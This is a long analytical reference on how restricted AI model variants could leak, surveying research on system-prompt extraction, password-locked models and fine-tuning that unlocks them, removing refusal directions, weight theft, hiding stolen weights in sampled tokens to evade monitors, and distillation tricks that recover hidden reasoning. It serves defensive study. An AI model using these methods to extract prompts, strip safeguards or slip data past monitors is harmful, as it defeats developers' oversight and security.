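In 2023 a user got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its full system prompt, including its code name, Sydney. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured how often such attempts work. They gave 11 language models secret prompts from three collections and counted an attempt as successful if it recovered at least 90% of a prompt's tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. They succeeded for 86% of the prompts on GPT-4 and for between 68% and 95% on the other models. On GPT-4 they recovered every sentence word for word in 63% of cases, at a cost of less than a dollar per prompt.

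Some of the models, including GPT-4, mark where the system prompt ends and the user's text begins, but this did not protect them. The researchers could usually tell when an extraction had worked, because different queries produced the same text.

More recent models seem to reveal less of the exact wording of their prompts. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) tested an automated agent on 41 commercial models. It reported success on all of them, but success meant only that repeated attempts gave similar answers. One model, xAI's Grok, quoted its actual prompt. For 68% of the models, the agent got little more than a basic self-description and generic principles. Some of these descriptions may not have come from a hidden prompt, since 11 models named the wrong company as their developer.

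The same researchers also ran a more informative test with prompts they knew, on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. The extracted text's similarity to the real prompt averaged 0.72, where 1 means identical. Telling the models not to reveal the prompt lowered the average to 0.68, and a long defence describing known attacks lowered it to 0.59. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction slightly raised the score. All four models now have successors, which may resist extraction better.

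Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested an older attack on 150 prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. The attack recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured, and it also did worse when the service showed only the model's final answer, not its reasoning. The researchers then designed an attack for these conditions. On six agents that operate phones, websites and computers, its reconstructions were about 12% more faithful on average than those of earlier attacks.

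A developer should therefore expect users to learn roughly what a system prompt contains, and sometimes its exact words. If the prompt unlocks permissive behaviour with an ordinary sentence about who the user is, a rough idea is enough to unlock it, because an outsider can write a similar sentence. Checking that the sentence is in the system prompt does not help much, because customers who build on a developer's platform usually write their own system prompts.

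A random string is safer because a paraphrase would not reveal it, but a single exact extraction would. None of these studies measured how often current models reveal a random string. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that system prompts often contain credentials, even though models cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from a user's text. An account flag like OpenAI's avoids the problem because the conversation contains no secret to extract.

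### Passwords trained into the model

A developer can also train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to study whether safety testers could find abilities that a model does not normally show. They fine-tuned a capable model on good answers to prompts with the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. The resulting model wrote good code only when the prompt included the password.

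The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities by further fine-tuning, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one ability could also unlock others, even some behind a different password. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, trial-and-error training still often worked. All of these attacks required fine-tuning access, which someone who can only send the model text does not have.

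In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed using a password to serve approved users. They locked medical answers in three of Meta's Llama models behind a key of ten random tokens. With the key, their Llama 3 model scored 92.5 on medical questions, compared with 91.8 for a version that had similar medical training and no lock, so the lock did not measurably lower scores for approved users. Without the key, the model refused nearly all of these questions. But Llama 3 had scored 81.2 before any of this training, so the model had mostly learned to refuse to share knowledge that was already in its weights.

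SudoLM tested the lock only by trying 30 wrong keys on each model, none of which worked. This is weak evidence of security, because a ten-token key drawn from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, possible values. An attacker would be more likely to find the key in a leaked prompt, or to try a jailbreak or fine-tuning, than to guess it.

Memorable phrases make weaker keys. In *Identity Lock*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) locked six open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini behind a greeting containing an invented name, to protect companies whose API keys leak. Without the greeting, the open models answered fewer than 1% of questions in most tests and 14% in the worst. GPT-4o mini answered 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19% of medical dialogue questions.

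They also tried replacing the key with other words. When the key was an ordinary dictionary word, each of three synonyms opened the lock almost every time, and two unrelated words opened it for 17% and 33% of questions. The invented name was more secure, but one of three similar names still opened the lock for nearly every question. The lock also sometimes made the model less accurate for approved users. On one set of questions, a Mistral model's accuracy fell from 51% to 36% even with the correct greeting.

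*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) showed that carefully written prompts could get past several password locks without any fine-tuning. It proposed a system without passwords, in which the provider's server checks what each customer may use and attaches adapters, small sets of extra weights that make the model refuse everything else. Attacks on this system succeeded less than 5% of the time, and performance on permitted tasks fell by at most 7%. The locked features were commercial ones, such as mathematics and database queries, so it is unclear how well the method would restrict dangerous knowledge. Someone with the model's weights could also bypass the restrictions by leaving the adapters off.

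Newer methods also try to make the model's behaviour depend on permissions. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) proposes building permission checks into a model's reasoning, while *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity to match the user's permissions. The second method leaves the restricted knowledge in the model because, according to the paper, it is too entangled with general ability to separate cleanly.

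Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that output filters and special training only make leaks of confidential company data less likely. Under their rule, users may access a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document used in the fine-tuning. Microsoft, where they work, applies this rule in its product Copilot Tuning. The rule suits documents that already have access lists, but it would be very hard to apply to skill at finding software flaws, which a model can learn from huge amounts of public code.

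*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a lock meant to hold even if everyone has the weights. The key is a list of weights to swap, covering about 5% of the model. The developer trains the restricted ability only in the rearranged version. In one test, the model recalled all 400 invented biographies with the key and none without it. The researchers, acting as attackers, then fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, but it still could not recall any of the others. Applying part of the key recovered almost nothing until that part exceeded 90% of the key.

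This lock added only about 5% overhead to training, but evidence that it works is limited. The larger of the two models tested had 650 million weights, and the locked abilities were harmless. Recalling unrelated facts is also a narrow test, because a practical skill might be easier to recover from examples. The researchers offer no mathematical proof of security, and the method left traces that partly revealed which weights the key moves. Approved users could also easily leak the key, which would be only about 266 kilobytes even for a model with 100 billion weights.

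### How little separates refusal from compliance

Refusal training leaves most of the dangerous abilities in the public version's weights, and someone who can change those weights can often undo the training with little effort. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on very few examples removed a model's safety training.

Unlocking a model may not even require fine-tuning. While a model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a many-dimensional space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, identified one direction in this space that largely controlled whether chat models refused. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed this direction, the models refused less often and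 gave unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

Later work suggests that refusal is more complicated. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Several components of refusal remained after the researchers removed a direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A model may therefore comply with a request that it still represents as harmful.

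These findings weaken the claim that a single direction controls refusal, but they do not make refusal training a much safer barrier. If many directions control refusal, an attacker has more ways to suppress it. The separate signal for harmfulness might help a developer monitor a hosted model, but it would not help after a theft because the thief would have no reason to run the monitor.

### Keeping knowledge out of one version

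A more robust approach is to train the public version without the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data. The resulting models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about related biology, and their general abilities suffered only slightly.

Filtering requires a separate full training run for each version a developer wants. Gradient routing could avoid this. A model learns by adjusting its weights after each batch of text, and the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) limits the adjustments from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues used this method in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) to build GRAM, a model with removable modules. Most of the team work at the research company AE Studio, and two work at Anthropic.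 The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language. An operator can turn a module off for users who lack approval.

The researchers measured each version's knowledge of a subject with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the version predicts text on that subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. They ran their most detailed comparison on children's stories, treating some topics as restricted. The table shows the average ratios for filtering, GRAM and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that tries to remove knowledge after training. Good separation means a high ratio on permitted topics and a low one on removed topics.

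| Method | Permitted restricted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief retraining | Full training runs for five versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 | Five |
| GRAM | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 | One |
| MaxEnt | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 | One, then a separate edit for each version |

The ratios for removed topics look high because much of the skill needed to predict a story is general knowledge of English. On the real subjects, GRAM also performed about as well as filtering in a model with 800 million weights, while retraining mostly reversed the unlearning. Across models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, both methods removed knowledge more thoroughly in larger models.

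GRAM did much better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. This matters because no developer can label every document correctly.

The retraining tests assumed an attacker with few resources and only about half a million tokens of text on each real subject. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the missing knowledge even in filtered models. The attacker would still need to collect the missing material and teach it to the model, which should take much more work than getting a model to answer a question it had refused.

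Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM at the scale of leading models or after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They measured how well it predicts text, which is only a rough guide to what it could help someone do. Cybersecurity may be especially hard to separate because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming.

Separating out the knowledge protects only the version without it. Someone with a stolen login for the less restricted variant would still have full access to that variant. With GRAM, a thief who copied the complete model would get every module.

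### What an attacker would have to obtain

The table ranks the constructions by how hard it would be for an outsider to get the permissive behaviour from a hosted service, easiest first. Locks have two rows because a phrase and an account flag offer very different protection. The third column covers an attacker who already has the model's weights.

| Construction | What an outsider needs | Further work with the weights | Where it exists |
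|---|---|---|---|
| Lock opened by a phrase | The phrase, a close imitation or a prompt that gets past the lock | Fine-tuning, sometimes on one example | Laboratory models |
| Lock opened by an account flag | A vetted user's login | Probably removing refusals | OpenAI's Daybreak |
| Shared weights with classifiers lifted | A vetted user's login | Removing the remaining refusals | Anthropic's Mythos models |
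| Model fine-tuned to refuse less | A vetted user's login, sometimes from an approved network address | Little or none | OpenAI's cyber models |
| Model never trained to refuse | The access of an employee or outside tester | None | Developers' internal work and testing |

The three constructions that depend on a vetted login rank almost equally, and their order matters less than how well the developer and its customers protect accounts. OpenAI's allowlist for GPT-6 Cyber is an advantage because a stolen key would not work from an unapproved network.

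The evidence on removing refusals comes mainly from small open models, because outside researchers cannot edit the weights of Claude or GPT. These larger models probably have the same weakness, since their developers also teach them to refuse through further training, but removing their refusals could take a different amount of work.

Someone may also be able to change a model without stealing it. Su and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to lock GPT-4o mini, and Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest that a similar service could unlock a password-locked model. A developer that relied on such a lock would have to keep outsiders from fine-tuning the locked model, or carefully screen the training examples they submit.

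## Theft of weights and copying through queries

Someone who wants the model itself, rather than access to it, can steal its weights or train a copy on its answers. Trusted access programmes usually add little to the risk of weight theft, because vetted users never receive the weights. The risk grows if a variant runs on a partner's or a government's machines, because the weights could be stolen from there too. Anyone with an account can try to copy a model through its answers, so the added risk of copying depends on whether a vetted account's answers are more useful for training a copy than a public account's.

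### Extra copies of the weights

Anthropic's public and restricted models share the same weights, so lifting the classifiers for a few customers gives a thief no new target if the same servers run both. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the services that offer its main commercial models, so those companies' data centres presumably already hold copies. A fine-tuned variant such as GPT-6 Cyber adds a second set of weights, but a thief who can reach it can probably reach the ordinary model too.

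Anthropic further trained its Claude Gov models to refuse fewer national security requests. The models run on the Secret and Top Secret clouds that Amazon operates for the US government. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. In February, the most capable version was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than Anthropic's best model at the time, and Anthropic did not monitor how people used it. The classified setting shuts out most outside attackers, but it also puts more permissive weights where Anthropic's staff cannot monitor them. Insiders can still steal from classified networks, as Schulte did when he copied the CIA's tools.

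### What a thief can do with the weights

If someone steals a model's weights, it hardly matters which variant they took. The account checks and classifiers run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a stolen copy, and the thief can undo the refusal training. Someone who stole the weights of Fable, the public model, could therefore do everything a Mythos customer can, and could soon do more.

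Running a stolen model is also far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, a thief needs only a description of how the model's parts fit together, which they might be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. The report puts the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

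If the thief publishes the weights, the developer is in the same position as a company that released them on purpose. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that licence terms are hard to enforce once anyone can download the weights. They cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

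RAND based its 2024 report on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 ways to attack the weights, in nine categories. The first two, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, are running unauthorised code, for example through an unpatched flaw, and compromising existing credentials. Others include physical access, attacks through suppliers, and bribing or coercing staff.

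RAND then defined five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that each should stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises them roughly as follows.

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional attackers who are opportunistic and make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
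| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those organisations, though RAND claims only that this is plausible |

The levels are useful as a common vocabulary, but RAND's estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks are rounded averages of expert opinion, not measurements. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks.

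Several groups have since turned the levels into more detailed plans. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people that wanted to make SL5 possible for US laboratories within three years. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) followed in August with a design for SL5 buildings that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data through in only one direction.

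Work on less demanding standards is also under way. An agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists a talk on a RAND standard for SL3, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes a NIST draft with basic recommendations. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to research ideas, which are harder to guard than weights because someone can pass them on in a short conversation. RAND thinks most leading developers might already take the measures it sets out for the lower levels. These documents describe what a developer should build, but no public audit appears to show which level any developer has reached.

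### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic's February report says that its ASL-3 protections should stop most attempts at theft by criminals, activists and corporate spies. The claim does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, roughly ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders". That term includes anyone, whatever their skill, who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The claim therefore seems to fall slightly short of SL3, which is supposed to cover insiders.

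The August Risk Report kept these exclusions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic wrote that no leading developer can yet stop the excluded attackers. This is a serious gap for Mythos, because Anthropic judged the model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

That judgement led the company to reorganise its work in early April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features until they had met set targets. In a post on 31 August it listed the results:

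- It reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays active all the time, so a thief who takes over such an account can use it at once.
- It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. An intruder who gets in then still has to find or create a way to send the weights out.
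- It made internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate, retired old shared systems and expanded its monitoring of individual machines.

These steps added to controls already in place in February. For example, a second employee has to approve access to the weights, privileged users have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject valid credentials that come from an unapproved network. Together, these measures should make theft considerably harder, but how much harder is difficult to say because Anthropic has not published how many accounts still have standing access, and the August report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls it lists.

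### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, notes that nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on by word of mouth. A developer can therefore slow a theft by capping how fast data may leave the systems that hold the weights. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to copy one terabyte.

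| What the thief copies | At 1 megabyte a second | At 100 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 2.8 hours |
| An add-on that removes refusals, 1 gigabyte | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |

A security team has more than a week to notice the theft of the full weights at the slower rate, but the thief could finish overnight at the faster one.

A cap gives almost no protection to small files. The add-on in the table is a set of extra weights that changes how the main model behaves. It is useless without that model, so its theft matters mainly when the thief already has the main weights or the developer has published them. The secret key in El Feghali and colleagues' proposed lock would be even smaller, and a thief could copy it out in a fraction of a second.

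The cap also has to cover all machines together. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. With a terabyte model, each server would have to send only 100 megabytes, which takes 100 seconds at 1 megabyte a second. A developer also can't set the total cap below what its customers need. In Rinberg and colleagues' example, a service sends out about a terabyte a day, so an attacker who could use all of that traffic could steal a terabyte model in one day.

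### Weights hidden in answers

Even a server with no other outbound connection has to answer customers, and an intruder who controls it can hide data in the answers. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random seed to pick a token. The intruder can make the server pick a different but still plausible token to stand for a 0 or a 1. The text reads normally, and whoever receives it can decode the hidden data.

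Rinberg and colleagues' defence is to rerun the prompt on a trusted server with the same seed. The two runs should produce the same tokens except for occasional differences caused by rounding in the chips. On an open model with 30 billion weights, their method cut the information that an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount, which would stretch the one-day theft to more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

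A model that takes 200 days to steal will have lost much of its commercial value. Mythos 5.2 came out 216 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with two other Mythos models in between. But the danger lasts longer, because an outdated Mythos could still find unpatched flaws in software.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a detector that adds up weak evidence over many answers. They set it to keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, however long it runs, provided normal traffic stays similar to the traffic used to calibrate it. They resampled recorded answers into 1,000 streams for each of four open models. The detector raised no false alarms, and when the intruder did not know the seed, it caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model.

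An intruder who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to tokens where two candidates were almost tied, and those changes look like rounding error. On the model Qwen3-32B, the detector caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it missed a slightly faster leak of 0.030 bits per token in every stream. The streams ended after 250 answers, so a longer test might have caught some of these leaks.

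Such a leak would be far too slow to steal a whole model. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day, at roughly four bytes per token, would need almost three years to produce that many. But the same service could leak a 1-gigabyte add-on in about a day.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the 2025 method with an alarm that went off at the first token it rated dangerous. It missed every leak by an intruder without the seed and flagged nearly all the normal traffic. These failures may be due largely to the alarm rule, since the earlier paper gave no method for combining evidence from many answers. Still, the result suggests that the 200-fold slowdown would be hard to achieve in practice with that method alone. An Anthropic employee helped write both papers, but it is unclear whether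 the company runs a detector of this kind.

### Recovering part of a model through ordinary queries

Hiding weights in answers requires control of the server, which vetted users do not have. But an outsider can sometimes work out a small part of the weights through ordinary queries, as Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 50,000 scores but only 2,000 internal numbers, so the scores can vary in only 2,000 independent ways. With enough sets of scores, an attacker can calculate the length of the internal list and reconstruct the layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

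One attack used queries to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The researchers estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. One layer is far too little to run a model. A vetted account would help an attacker only if it revealed more than a public account does about the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

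### Distillation campaigns

Distillation is training a "student" model on answers collected from a strong "teacher" model. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI object when competitors do it secretly.

Anthropic first disclosed such campaigns in February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them.

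| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic is also the only source for the figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

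The laboratories reached Claude mostly through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Moonshot found prompts more cheaply by using its own customers' requests. According to Anthropic, it secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of them to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

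Copiers especially want the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it teaches a student model how to reach the answer. Claude normally shows only a summary of its reasoning and returns a coded reference to the full text. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then scaled up the few that worked. Anthropic has since made it harder for new accounts to edit the conversation that comes before Claude's reasoning, a common step in such attacks.

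### How much ability carries over

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model gives one measured example of copying a model's skill through its outputs. The company trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The Qwen model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, while R1 scored 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without those examples, it reached only 47%. A much smaller model therefore acquired most of R1's skill at these problems. Skill at long tasks, such as breaking into a network, may be harder to copy.

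Anthropic's own experiments suggest that distillation also transfers dangerous abilities. Anthropic found that it could considerably improve a student model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. A student could also gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, probably because general reasoning helps with both. The student did not acquire the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has not published scores for these experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect is.

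If the finding is right, blocking dangerous subjects in the public model only partly protects it from copying. Anthropic therefore also tries to make ordinary answers less useful for training. On Fable 5, a smaller model shortens and rewrites much of the text Claude writes between steps of a task. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic tested its defences by training models on real transcripts. These models improved clearly less in coding and cyber skills, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who deliberately try to evade them.

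### Whether vetted accounts are better sources

For most subjects, a vetted account is no better than a public one for copying the model through queries. Fable's answers are as good as Mythos's unless a classifier intervenes, and someone trying to copy the model can open thousands of public accounts.

Vetted accounts get cybersecurity answers that Fable withholds, and Zhipu's campaign shows that copiers want them. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, the company built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's top model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Zhipu's campaign appears to be the only case in the September report involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. A login to Mythos would have given Zhipu the solutions it wanted.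 Mythos may also have been easier to learn from, since the rewriting of text between steps apparently applied only to Fable 5 when the August report was prepared.

Someone copying a model through queries might not need many accounts. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the model trained on them at high-risk tasks. An organisation with 25 approved users, each saving 20 conversations a day, would have 10,000 in 20 days. That is a normal amount of use for a security team, so the volume alone would not reveal the copying. The contractors' key to Mythos Preview worked for about two weeks, which could have been long enough for an automated program to collect that many.

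Anthropic knows the name of each vetted organisation and can usually search its last 30 days of traffic, so a laboratory would find it hard to collect millions of exchanges through a vetted account without being noticed. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which is fairly good evidence against a large campaign but not against a small one. Vetted accounts are probably much better than ordinary ones for a copier who wants a few thousand examples of expert hacking, but worse for one who wants to copy Claude's general ability.

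Someone trying to copy the model could also obtain a vetted user's conversations without the user's knowledge. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from applications and routing services that log the conversations passing through them. If a penetration tester connects Mythos to such an application or service, the logs could be sold and used to train a copy.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it verifies customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, because every other way to use the model without safeguards then becomes more difficult.

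## Estimating the chance of a leak

The chance that a less restricted variant leaks depends on how many people can use it, for how long, and how often such people leak. Let N be the number of users, t the number of years, and p the leak rate, meaning the average number of leaks per person-year. A person-year is one person holding access for one year. If every user is equally likely to leak and one user's leak makes no other more likely, the expected number of leaks is pNt, and the chance of at least one is

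1 − exp(−pNt)

The term exp(−pNt) is the chance of no leak. When the chance of at least one leak is small, it nearly equals pNt, so doubling the number of users or years almost doubles it.

Suppose 150 organisations have 20 users each, or 3,000 people. TechSpot reported that about 150 organisations received Mythos Preview, though other outlets reported about 50 in April and 200 by June. The 20 users per organisation and the three leak rates in the table are this reference's own assumptions.

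| Leaks per person-year | Chance of a leak in six months | Chance of a leak in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 99.8% |

At the middle rate, the programme's chance of a leak would reach 50% after about 2.3 years. With 5,000 users, roughly the number Anthropic's Specialized Access tier could hold, the two-year chance at that rate would be 63%. But the leak rate matters far more than the number of users, and nobody appears to have measured it for a trusted access programme.

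### Espionage by people with clearances

US espionage cases provide the longest record of vetted people breaking trust. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, using a database kept by a Defense Department research centre. Of the 67 who began after 1989, 37 held a security clearance when they started.

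Turning this into a rate requires the number of people with clearances, which is uncertain for most of the period. The total of 4.9 million for October 2012 was only the third official count, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. The total had fallen to just over 4 million by late 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). In ODNI's 2019 figures, about 70% of people eligible for access had it. This reference therefore assumes an average of 3 million people with access over the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, or 78 million person-years. Thirty-seven offenders in that time is about one per 2 million person-years.

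The true leak rate must be higher, because Herbig could count only people whom investigators had caught, and some who began before 2015 may not yet have been caught. If the government catches one offender in 20, the rate rises to about 1 in 100,000, the lowest rate in the example. The database also covers only serious crimes, so it would not include someone who lent a colleague a login. Past rates may also differ from the current one. According to an essay on the psychology of leaking published by the CIA, leaking was not a leading threat in 2003 but has since become one.

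People without clearances also obtained secrets, and made up 29 of the 67 recent offenders. Of the 62 such offenders since 1947, 21 had an accomplice with access and five stole classified material, one of them a messenger at a transcription firm who took pages meant for destruction. For an AI model, N should therefore include everyone who can reach the variant, such as the developer's staff and suppliers. A count of Project Glasswing's customers would have left out the contractors involved in the Mythos Preview leak.

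### Grimes's model of shared secrets

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a formula very similar to the one above to estimate how long a large group can keep a secret. Its leak rates come from three scandals that insiders exposed: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory.

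For each scandal, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and worked backwards to p, the chance of a leak per person per year. PRISM, with 30,000 NSA employees over six years, gave a p of about 1 in 240,000. Tuskegee gave almost the same rate. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave about 1 in 4,100. Using the lowest rate, he calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, but only about 1,250 could keep it for ten years at the same risk.

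In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) soon pointed out that the formula made the chance of exposure fall over time for shrinking groups, which is impossible because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. Grimes fixed the formula about a month later in a *Correction* (2016), and his results for groups of constant size did not change. Another reader in the same discussion objected that three cases could not support a general leak rate when the rate for one was more than 50 times the rates for the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none. That may be a fair defence of the paper, but an estimate for AI models needs a much narrower range.

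Another problem affects even groups of constant size. Grimes treats the yearly probability of a leak as if it were a rate, so his formula never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know the secret. He kept this feature when he restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The error makes little difference when leaks are rare. But for 3,000 users and a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 per person per year, his formula puts the chance of a leak within six months at 38% instead of 78%.

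The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticised the evidence behind Grimes's leak rates. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes the estimated rate too high. He also counted whole workforces instead of the people who knew, which makes it too low. If only 1,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, an assumption made here for illustration, the rate from that case would be 30 times higher.

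Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006, seven years before Snowden's leaks, AT&T technician Mark Klein described the NSA's access to the company's data, and little happened. This objection matters a lot for AI models, because a stolen login works whether or not the public believes it exists. Grimes's method would miss most such leaks. However, the insiders in Grimes's cases wanted to expose wrongdoing, a motive that someone using a model to find software flaws will rarely have.

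### Theft from loyal users

A loyal, vetted user can still cause a leak if someone steals their credentials. Credential theft is common among the known cases of unauthorised access to AI models, but espionage statistics hardly cover it.

No developer appears to have published how often vetted users' credentials are stolen. The evaluator METR had an API key stolen in March 2026. It has far fewer than 1,000 staff, so one theft in a year is a rate above 1 in 1,000 per person-year. That is probably higher than the usual rate, because METR is used here as an example only because it reported a theft. The stolen key also gave access only to public models.

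Credential theft could easily cause more leaks than disloyal users. Suppose that each year thieves steal one usable credential per 1,000 users, and one user in 100,000 leaks deliberately. Under these assumed rates, theft would cause about 99% of the leaks, and stricter background checks would barely reduce the total.

### The feedback platforms as a check

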